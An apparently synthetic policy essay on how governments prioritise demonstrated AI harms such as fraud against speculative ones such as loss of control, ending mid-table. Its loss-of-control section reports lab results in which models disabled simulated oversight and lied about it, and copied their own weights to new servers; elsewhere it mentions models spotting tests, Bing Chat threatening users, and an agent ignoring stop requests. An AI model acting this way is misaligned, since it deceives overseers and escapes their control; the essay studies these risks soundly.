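# How policymakers triage speculative and demonstrated AI harms under deep uncertainty

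## What has to be decided, and why AI makes it hard

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm that governments can count, and it may cause kinds of harm that have never happened. Criminals use AI systems to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail. Some researchers also fear a catastrophe caused by a system acting outside anyone's control, which has not yet happened. The same ministries have to deal with both problems. Each has one budget and few people who understand the technology, so money and staff time spent on one harm are not available for another.

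Triage means deciding which harms get those limited resources first, which ones officials only watch, and which they leave alone. The term comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients because they cannot treat everyone at once. Policymakers have a growing number of AI harms to sort. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to act before failures become routine. Part of the rise may come from better reporting, and the counts don't measure how severe each incident was.

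Regulators have sorted problems in this way for decades, an approach known as risk-based regulation. It spread in Britain in the 1990s as a way to put scarce staff where they were most needed and to ease the burden on low-risk firms (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists what any such regulator must do: identify who or what is at risk, set a tolerable level of risk, assess the risks, categorize them, and allocate resources by category. The European Union's AI Act follows this pattern. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, requires assessments of high-risk systems, such as those that manage employment, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone.

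The method works best for hazards that someone can measure. European meat inspectors, for example, can test a carcass for salmonella. Fry objects that for some AI technologies, nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the bad outcome. A regulator can still assign such a technology to a category, but must then rely on judgement, including about whose interests count.

### Demonstrated and speculative harms

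A demonstrated harm has occurred and been documented, even if its size remains poorly measured. A speculative harm has not yet occurred in the world, but people infer it from argument, models or laboratory tests. "Speculative" here describes the kind of evidence, not how plausible the harm is, and a demonstrated harm may be small.

Most AI harms lie somewhere between the speculative and demonstrated ends. The fullest survey of them is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which over 100 experts helped produce under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. AI-assisted fraud is near the demonstrated end. The survey found that its occurrence is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited, so a minister who asks how much money it costs the country may get no good answer.

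AI-enabled cyberattacks have been moving from speculative to demonstrated harm. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result came from a test setting, but by the time of the survey, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were also using AI in actual operations. The harm from AI-assisted biological weapons is more speculative. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. This is evidence of a possible capability, which policymakers can take seriously without waiting for an attack, but it doesn't show how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop an attacker.

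Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is among the more speculative harms. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. They also reported that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

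### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" covers any chance of something bad. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), limited it to cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, from calculation or from past statistics, and used "uncertainty" for cases where it is not. An insurer of ten thousand houses cannot tell which will burn, but it can tell roughly how many. Card fraud is similar because there are many past cases to count. A first catastrophe from an uncontrolled AI system would be a unique event, with no group of similar cases to count.

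Knight observed that people facing a unique event still turn their opinions into odds and act on them as they would on any others. He thought that for an isolated decision it made no practical difference whether the odds were measurable. People usually treat each decision as one of many, but he allowed an exception when a person's whole fortune or life is at stake. Losses average out only for someone who can keep betting. Both points recur in arguments about AI catastrophe, the first as a reason to estimate its probability and the second as a reason not to treat that estimate like an insurer's.

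Deep uncertainty is broader than Knightian uncertainty. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research institute RAND, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Loss of control raises all three problems. Researchers disagree about how an AI system would escape control, and therefore about whether any given safeguard would help prevent it. They also disagree about how likely it is. Even people who agreed on both could differ over how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against certain losses to fraud victims today. More data might eventually settle the disagreement about likelihood, but it will not settle how to weigh the losses.

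Some properties of AI make its effects hard to model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, in which small changes can have outsized effects and faults can spread from one network to another. Training performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. The paper's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to struggle with them for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. If a leading mathematician can misjudge the pace of AI in mathematics, a ministry's forecast of AI-enabled crime should have wide margins of error.

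### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive here means acting against a risk that later proves non-existent or minor. In their search for real cases, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) count both regulating non-existent risks and over-regulating small ones. A false negative means failing to act on a risk that later proves real.

Officials can judge a warning only by how strong its evidence looks, and some true warnings look weaker than some false ones. Raising the bar for action therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a ministry receives 100 warnings, of which 20 are true. With a low bar, it acts on 18 true warnings and 32 false ones, and misses two real dangers. With a higher bar, it acts on 11 true warnings and four false ones, and misses nine real dangers. Better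 evidence could reduce both errors by making true warnings easier to distinguish from false ones.

Scientists have good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting a finding, because later research builds on it and a false one does damage for years. Toxicologists therefore declare a substance toxic only when the chance of a false positive is slight. According to a review of *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), Cranor argues that this caution makes it more likely that a substance that does cause cancer will pass as harmless. Regulators who adopt the same standard take on the same risk. How much proof governments should demand is itself disputed, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of some risks.

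Neither error is always worse. According to a discussion of risk assessment from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should balance the social costs of both errors rather than try to eliminate either. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, calls the stakes of over-regulating advanced AI minuscule beside those of under-regulating it. Grace may be right about the size of the worst outcomes, but that does not settle how a ministry should divide its budget, because a false positive there does more than inconvenience industry. The National Academies also point out that the protection caution offers depends on its not incurring significant opportunity costs. Under a fixed budget it always has some, because money spent on a danger that turns out not to exist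 can't go to fraud victims, and money spent on fraud victims can't go to preventing a speculative danger that turns out to be real.

### Acting too early and acting too late

In practice, governments mostly choose between acting now and acting later, when they hope to know more. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. Their survey makes no policy recommendations and offers no rule for choosing between acting early and waiting.

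It does explain why the evidence comes so slowly. It sets out ten difficulties in four groups, and the first two groups, gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information, create the dilemma. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gives a particular output. Tests before release are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one study, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a regulator looking only at the scores would have missed the problem. Developers know what data they used and what problems arose in training, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot easily check by repeating the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

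The other two groups, market failures and weak institutions, would remain even if the evidence were good. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and many of the people AI harms are not the company's customers. Legislation takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. Some rules, for instance, apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers have since found ways to raise performance by using more computation when the model is in use. Even the survey's lead writers published an interim update in October 2025 because one report a year could not capture the pace of change, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

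Policymakers' power to act may shrink while the evidence grows, a problem that the evidence dilemma, as stated here, only partly captures. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. The best-known version of the Collingridge dilemma, reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. A young technology can still take many forms, but its effects show only once people use it widely. By then firms have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change.

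Kolt and colleagues argue that, contrary to ordinary administrative instinct, the case for strong action against a harm that spreads can weaken as information improves. Closing borders early in a pandemic may contain it even though the evidence is thin, but may achieve little by the time the evidence is excellent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, goes further in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He argues that several basic disputes about advanced AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. If so, waiting for them to be resolved amounts to deciding not to act.

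Societies have controlled some technologies in time, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never do. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds many successes over several decades. Some technologies were new but did their damage through pollutants that regulators already understood. Others, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, were hard to analyse but were confined to a few closely supervised facilities or built to highly standardised designs, with layers of safeguards. Control was hardest where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the damage depended on how people chose to use the technology, or where one name covered a loose collection of activities. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

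That is a reason not to ask whether "AI" in general is controllable. Much AI-assisted fraud passes through banks and payment systems that governments already supervise, so it somewhat resembles the familiar pollutant. Loss of control would involve a new mechanism in systems that private companies are still redesigning. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling (2018) stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he devoted much of his work to remedies, such as keeping options open and preferring decisions that later governments can correct.

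### A ministry with €0.5bn

A simple example with invented numbers helps to compare the methods for dealing with these difficulties. A ministry has €0.5bn to spend over five years on two programmes. It can give all the money to one or half to each, and each programme's benefit is proportional to its funding.

The fraud programme addresses a demonstrated harm. AI-assisted fraud will cost the country €20bn over the period without the programme, which, if fully funded, prevents 10% of those losses, a benefit of €2bn.

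The catastrophe programme addresses a speculative harm, a disaster from an uncontrolled AI system that would cost €2 trillion. The probability of the disaster over the period is *p*. With full funding, the programme cuts that probability by one tenth, so the expected loss also falls by one tenth, or *p* × €200bn. The experts the ministry consults put *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

| How the ministry spends €0.5bn | Benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Benefit if *p* is 10% |
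|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | €2bn | €2bn |
| All on catastrophe | €0.2bn | €20bn |
| Half on each | €1.1bn | €11bn |

The figures for catastrophe are averages across possible futures, in each of which the disaster either happens or does not. If it does not happen, the ministry will have no way to tell whether its programme prevented it.

A real ministry would face a harder decision than the one in the example, which assumes that officials know how well both programmes work, that each extra euro achieves as much as the first, and that €2 trillion is an adequate measure of a catastrophe. Even the hundredfold range for *p* is narrower than some real disagreements. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision. That is five times the ministry's highest estimate, though it is for a different and much worse event and has no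 five-year limit.

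## Grading the evidence and deciding how much proof to demand

Before a ministry can rank harms, it has to judge how strong the evidence for each one is. Medicine has formal systems for this, such as GRADE, which reviewers use to rate how much they can trust the research behind a treatment. AI policy has no system as well established. An official may receive a court case, a company's test report and a philosopher's argument, all offered as evidence that AI is dangerous. A rough five-level scale helps to tell them apart.

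| Type of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argued mechanism | A sequence of steps could lead to the harm | Whether any real system would follow them |
| Laboratory demonstration | A real system behaves this way in a setting that researchers built | Whether it would do so in ordinary use |
| Capability test on a deployed model | A model already in use has a harmful ability | Whether anyone will exploit it, and what else would stop them |
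| Documented incidents | The harm has happened | How common it is, and how much of it AI caused |
| Measured harm in a population | How many people it affects, and how badly | What would reduce it |

A harm's place on the ladder reflects how much people know about it, not how bad it would be. New evidence can also weaken a warning, as when a large study fails to find an effect that a small one reported.

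### Where fraud, biological misuse and loss of control stand

The evidence for AI-assisted fraud has reached the level of documented incidents. A February 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and other people who sent smaller sums to scammers impersonating a loved one. There is also plenty of evidence at the lower levels. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

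The evidence doesn't show how much AI-enabled fraud there is in total. Most of it comes from databases of reported incidents, and many victims say nothing because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. For a related harm, sexual images made without consent, researchers surveyed over 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. A similar survey of fraud victims would move fraud towards the top of the ladder, although many victims would not know whether the voice on the phone was AI-generated. Researchers would also have to estimate how much of the fraud would have happened without AI.

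Evidence on biological misuse has reached the stage of capability tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That does not show that it would help a beginner make a weapon, so researchers also run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, but even that study used substitute tasks. Realistic tasks might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often test people on similar but harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

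Larger studies, in which beginners attempt the whole sequence on a harmless organism, would strengthen or weaken the evidence. If most participants failed because they could not obtain equipment or materials, concern should fall. A real plot would be stronger evidence if investigators could show what the AI had contributed, though governments hope the police would stop any such plot before it was carried out.

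The evidence for loss of control consists mainly of a theoretical argument and laboratory demonstrations. The argument goes back to computing pioneers such as Alan Turing. In Bengio and colleagues' version, loss of control requires three things: an AI system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory work bears on the first two. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

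Capability tests were more reassuring when the survey appeared. Models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, which an AI system would have to do to spread copies of itself. Results like these go out of date quickly, because the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. AI agents have since caused incidents in real use during 2026, though an incident that engineers can stop is less serious than loss of control.

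Evidence of loss of control would become stronger if models showed the same behaviour in ordinary work, without researchers steering them towards it, and if one model could combine the necessary abilities over weeks. Repeated failures to contain misbehaving agents would be stronger evidence still. The highest grade of evidence is of little use here, because nobody could measure the worst version of this harm in time to act on the result.

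### The case for demanding strong evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write safety commitments and follow them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

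The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues stated this position more carefully the same year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy to address it. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. In 2025 the group added that governments should help produce the evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers.

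Limited resources strengthen the case for a high standard of proof. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether governments should divert public energy to risks that nobody can quantify. Its author considers forecasts more than five years ahead almost useless for policy, and notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero. The point about forecasts is reasonable, but the base rate is of little use to a ministry, because nobody would survive an extinction to observe a different one.

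Officials who demand evidence are naturally led to govern by observable outcomes. They wait until AI affects people, measure the effect and regulate what they find. They can then check whether a rule works by seeing whether losses fall. They can also use existing laws. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, reviews 28 common concerns and concludes that most do not need AI-specific regulation.

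This approach also avoids committing the state to one group's picture of the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a leading text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI development freed from constraints, and critics who stress present injustice. It finds that each camp's story tends to treat AI's course as fixed, which narrows the policies that seem possible, and it favours pragmatic regulation instead. Three texts are thin evidence about three movements, but the warning is useful to an official whose advisers all come from one of them.

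Governing by outcomes works only if officials have time to react. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* suggests they will, because AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. That may hold for hospitals and power stations, which are cautious about new tools, but criminals don't have to be cautious. Bengio and colleagues found that defenders of critical systems struggle to adopt AI security tools because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. Slow adoption could therefore leave careful organisations further behind attackers.

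Waiting for proof also requires that the harm be visible and repairable. Fraud mostly meets this condition, because a ministry that reacts a year late has failed this year's victims but can still protect next year's. Loss of control does not, because the damage may be permanent. During the dispute over SB 1047, the AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote that ideally we would never have evidence of such a catastrophe. Even Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

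### Biases in the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply to Bommasani's 2024 article. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the evidence officials have is a skewed sample of what could be known, so a high standard of proof filters out some kinds of danger more than others. They name six sources of this bias.

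The first is selective disclosure by companies. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. The second is that some effects are harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but such models still describe different groups in subtly different ways. The third is a bias toward harms with precedents. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

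The remaining three concern the people who do the research. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and may overlook harms elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Their professional culture also prizes performance. Other scholars examined 100 influential machine learning papers and found far more attention to how well systems worked than to users' rights or ethical principles. Finally, the industry is deeply involved in the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

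The argument is convincing up to a point, but it does not particularly favour speculative harms. Subtle discrimination is happening now and is hard to measure, so officials who demand a high standard of proof would neglect it too. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser quoted in the same paper, dismissed action on AI discrimination because there had been no "massive evidence" of it. An official who knows that the evidence is biased also still needs to know how far to correct for it.

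### Manufactured doubt

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tactic through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research, publicised disagreement among scientists and then argued that it was too soon to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

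The parallel between doubts about AI risk and the denials of tobacco and fossil fuel companies is weaker than it looks. By 1965 researchers had measured the deaths associated with smoking in large populations, so the tobacco industry was disputing the strongest kind of evidence. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their own internal reports anticipated severe harm. By contrast, a person who doubts that AI will escape human control is questioning an extrapolation from arguments and laboratory results. Honest scientists also ask for more research, so the request isn't dishonest just because tobacco companies made it too.

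The history supports disclosure rules more strongly. In both cases companies knew things the public did not, and AI developers also know more about their systems than outsiders do. Conflicts of interest matter for the same reason. Casper and his co-authors found that five of the 17 signatories of Bommasani's 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose; one of them was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Bommasani's group did list such ties in its 2025 statement of its case.

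Transformer proposed a way to distinguish a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic. People who sincerely want evidence should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to act, and what they would then do. Officials have reason to suspect someone who asks for proof but can never describe it. Bommasani's group partly meets this test, since it called for a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses.

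### Matching the proof to the measure

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these, such as duties to register models or report incidents, produce the missing evidence. Bommasani's group applies its high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy.

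How much proof a measure requires should depend partly on how much would be lost by adopting it needlessly. Let *F* be the loss from acting on a false warning, *M* the loss from ignoring a true one, and *p* the probability that the warning is true. If acting prevents the harm completely, it has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

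Suppose that ignoring a true warning would cost €1bn. A registration rule that wastes €10m if the warning is false is worth adopting once the probability that the warning is true exceeds about 1%. A ban that wastes €500m needs a probability above 33%. Evidence that justifies the registration rule can therefore fall well short of justifying the ban.

AI companies sometimes do this themselves. In 2025, OpenAI switched on stricter biological safeguards for two products as a "precautionary approach", while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Input and output filters cost a company less than withholding a product, and it can remove them later.

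The formula needs a value for *p*, and under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on one. If *M* is the loss of everyone alive, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any measure passes, however expensive. Process rules are also more burdensome than their supporters acknowledge. Casper and his co-authors call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible beside the risks, but they are thinking mainly of the burden on companies. Government staff must also read the paperwork, and triage is meant to ration the time of those who can understand it.

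### Whether speculative risks distract from present harms

Some critics think that merely discussing AI catastrophe does damage. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a ministry that funds work on speculative harms may both use up money and weaken public concern about fraud or discrimination.

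*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this causal claim into steps. One version depends on talk of extinction increasing excitement about AI and investment in it, and on that excitement then drawing attention away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that the release of ChatGPT increased both investment and worry.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on individuals. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants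 then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how serious they would be.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, and a dash means they reported no result.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
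|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The one result that favours the critics is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

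Other message tests had similar results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises with messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Such warnings do not seem to compete strongly for the public's attention.

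However, a minister has to divide limited time and money among harms, while a survey participant can rate every harm nine out of ten. Reading five headlines once is also different from spending months in meetings about one subject. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

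Governments have varied in how much weight they give to speculative and demonstrated harms. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as dominated by existential risk. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, insisted in a speech alongside the summit that threats already causing harm also demanded action. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit and months after that spring's extinction warnings, still covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. Its author welcomed the change while resources were short, but still wanted policymakers to understand the threat.

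The survey by Bengio and colleagues is a clearer case of reallocation. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left these topics out, partly because other bodies, such as a new United Nations panel, were expected to address them, and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This moved expert time away from some present harms, although the 2026 edition still covered fraud. Whether anyone is worse off depends on whether the other bodies address the omitted topics.

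### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other Anthropic employees agreed, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

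The posts, as Solender described them, reported what insiders believed, not a new experiment, test result or incident. The belief was not new either. Leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement in May 2023 calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In an older survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Hubinger's figure is higher, but members of Congress could have read similar estimates years earlier.

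Testimony is still some evidence. Employees may have seen results that their company has not published, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak, which makes a selfish motive less likely. But an outsider cannot tell from a short post whether it reflects private evidence or a widely shared opinion. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month, so the estimate concerned systems that did not yet exist. The wider evidence had changed since February, because AI agents had by then caused real incidents. But Congress reacted when the posts appeared, which suggests that the main change that week was in how much attention the issue received.

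The proposals that followed differed greatly in how much would be lost if the warnings were wrong. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A committee would waste little and could question the people who gave the warnings, so the posts were reason enough to create one. The posts were a weak basis for a ban, which would need other evidence.

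One of the unmoved members, a senior Democrat, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. How extreme a prediction sounds is a poor test of its credibility, since a true warning of an extreme event would also sound extreme. The member still supported the select committee, because having the member's own staff learn the subject would be wasteful when a committee could do it for them.

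Doubts about priorities also returned. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion published two weeks after Coxon's post, asked whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), published the same day, the journalist Carl Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Congress, however, had little time to address either kind of harm. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and the AI-related bill its leaders planned to put to a vote dealt with data centres.

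Many Democrats said they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won at least one chamber. In the meantime, President Trump reached an accord with AI companies. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it left the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Such an accord gives Congress no independent way to find out whether Coxon and Hubinger had seen something the public had not.

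## Searching for harms that have not happened yet

Congress took up AI catastrophe in September 2026 because a former employee of one company posted a warning. Governments can also look for warnings themselves through horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of harms that are not yet on the agenda. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs that a known issue is emerging. A ministry already knows about fraud and loss of control and can follow them, but it needs exploratory scanning to find harms that nobody on its staff has thought of.

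### How a horizon scan works

Conservation scientists have scanned for new issues every year for well over a decade, and researchers in other fields have copied their method. The organisers first set the scope. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* was limited to issues that were emerging, relevant worldwide and not widely known among conservationists. A ministry could choose a narrower scope, such as harms from AI agents that might reach its country within five years and that no department is working on.

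The panel then collects candidate issues. Each of the 2014 panel's 20 core members suggested at least two issues, and at least 369 people contributed ideas. The panel ended up with 81 issues.

Many candidate harms rest on weak signals. For a new disease, a count of recorded cases is a strong signal, while a weak one might be a sudden rise in online searches about conjunctivitis, an example from *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025). Experts have to judge whether the rise means an outbreak or only a bad pollen season, and they learn whether they were right only by seeing if an outbreak appears. For AI, a weak signal might be a few programmers complaining online that a coding agent carried on after they told it to stop.

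Next, the organisers merge duplicates and check that the issues are about equally broad. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* explains that a very broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", contains many smaller ones and so tends to outscore each of them. "Misuse of AI" would outscore "cloned voices in calls to pension funds" for the same reason, although only the narrower issue is specific enough for policymakers to tell who should do what.

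Each member then scores every issue. The 2014 panel used a scale from 1 to 1,000, where a high score meant that an issue was poorly known and likely to have substantial effects, and a low score meant that it was well known or unlikely to matter much. The organisers converted each member's scores to ranks and averaged the ranks, so that members who used more of the scale didn't have more influence. Suppose one member scores issues A, B and C at 900, 890 and 880, and another scores them at 100, 300 and 500. Averaging the scores puts C well ahead, only because the second member spread the scores more widely. Averaging the ranks produces a three-way tie, which is fairer because the two members ranked the issues in opposite orders.

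Under this rule, a well-known danger scores close to 1 however severe it is. AI-assisted fraud would rank near the bottom, and by now so would loss of control. A ministry therefore cannot use the ranking to decide how to divide its budget, only to add new harms to the list it considers.

Scorers also need to know what "plausible" means. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), AI agents generated lists of AI risks, and five experts rated the risks' plausibility separately from their likelihood, because something can be feasible but very unlikely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases plausibility on the quality and direction of the evidence. It treats weak evidence as a reason to seek more, for instance through incident reporting, rather than to dismiss the risk. This approach suits horizon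 scans, where nearly all the evidence is weak.

After a first round of scoring, the panel discusses the highest-scoring issues and scores them again, a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for collecting expert judgements. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop and chose 15. Discussion lets specialists point out that an issue is already well known in their field, or that the evidence for it comes from a single doubtful paper.

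Finally, a person or office must be responsible for following up each item. An academic panel can publish its list but cannot require a government department to read it. The European Food Safety Authority runs its own scan, which it describes in *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*. Whoever writes the briefing note on an issue assesses it against set criteria, advisory groups discuss it, and the agency decides what to do next. In 2012 the agency proposed attaching probabilities to the criteria, but found them too difficult to estimate and never put the idea into practice.

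### How scenarios differ from forecasts

A scan produces a list of separate issues, whereas a scenario combines several developments into a description of one possible future. A forecast states how likely something is, such as "There is a 30% chance that AI will handle month-long professional tasks by 2030." A scenario describes a world in which AI does handle such tasks, so that officials can work out what they would need in it.

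In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios are based on published research, expert interviews and past trends. They also informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by Bengio and colleagues.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What they still need from people |
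|---|---|---|
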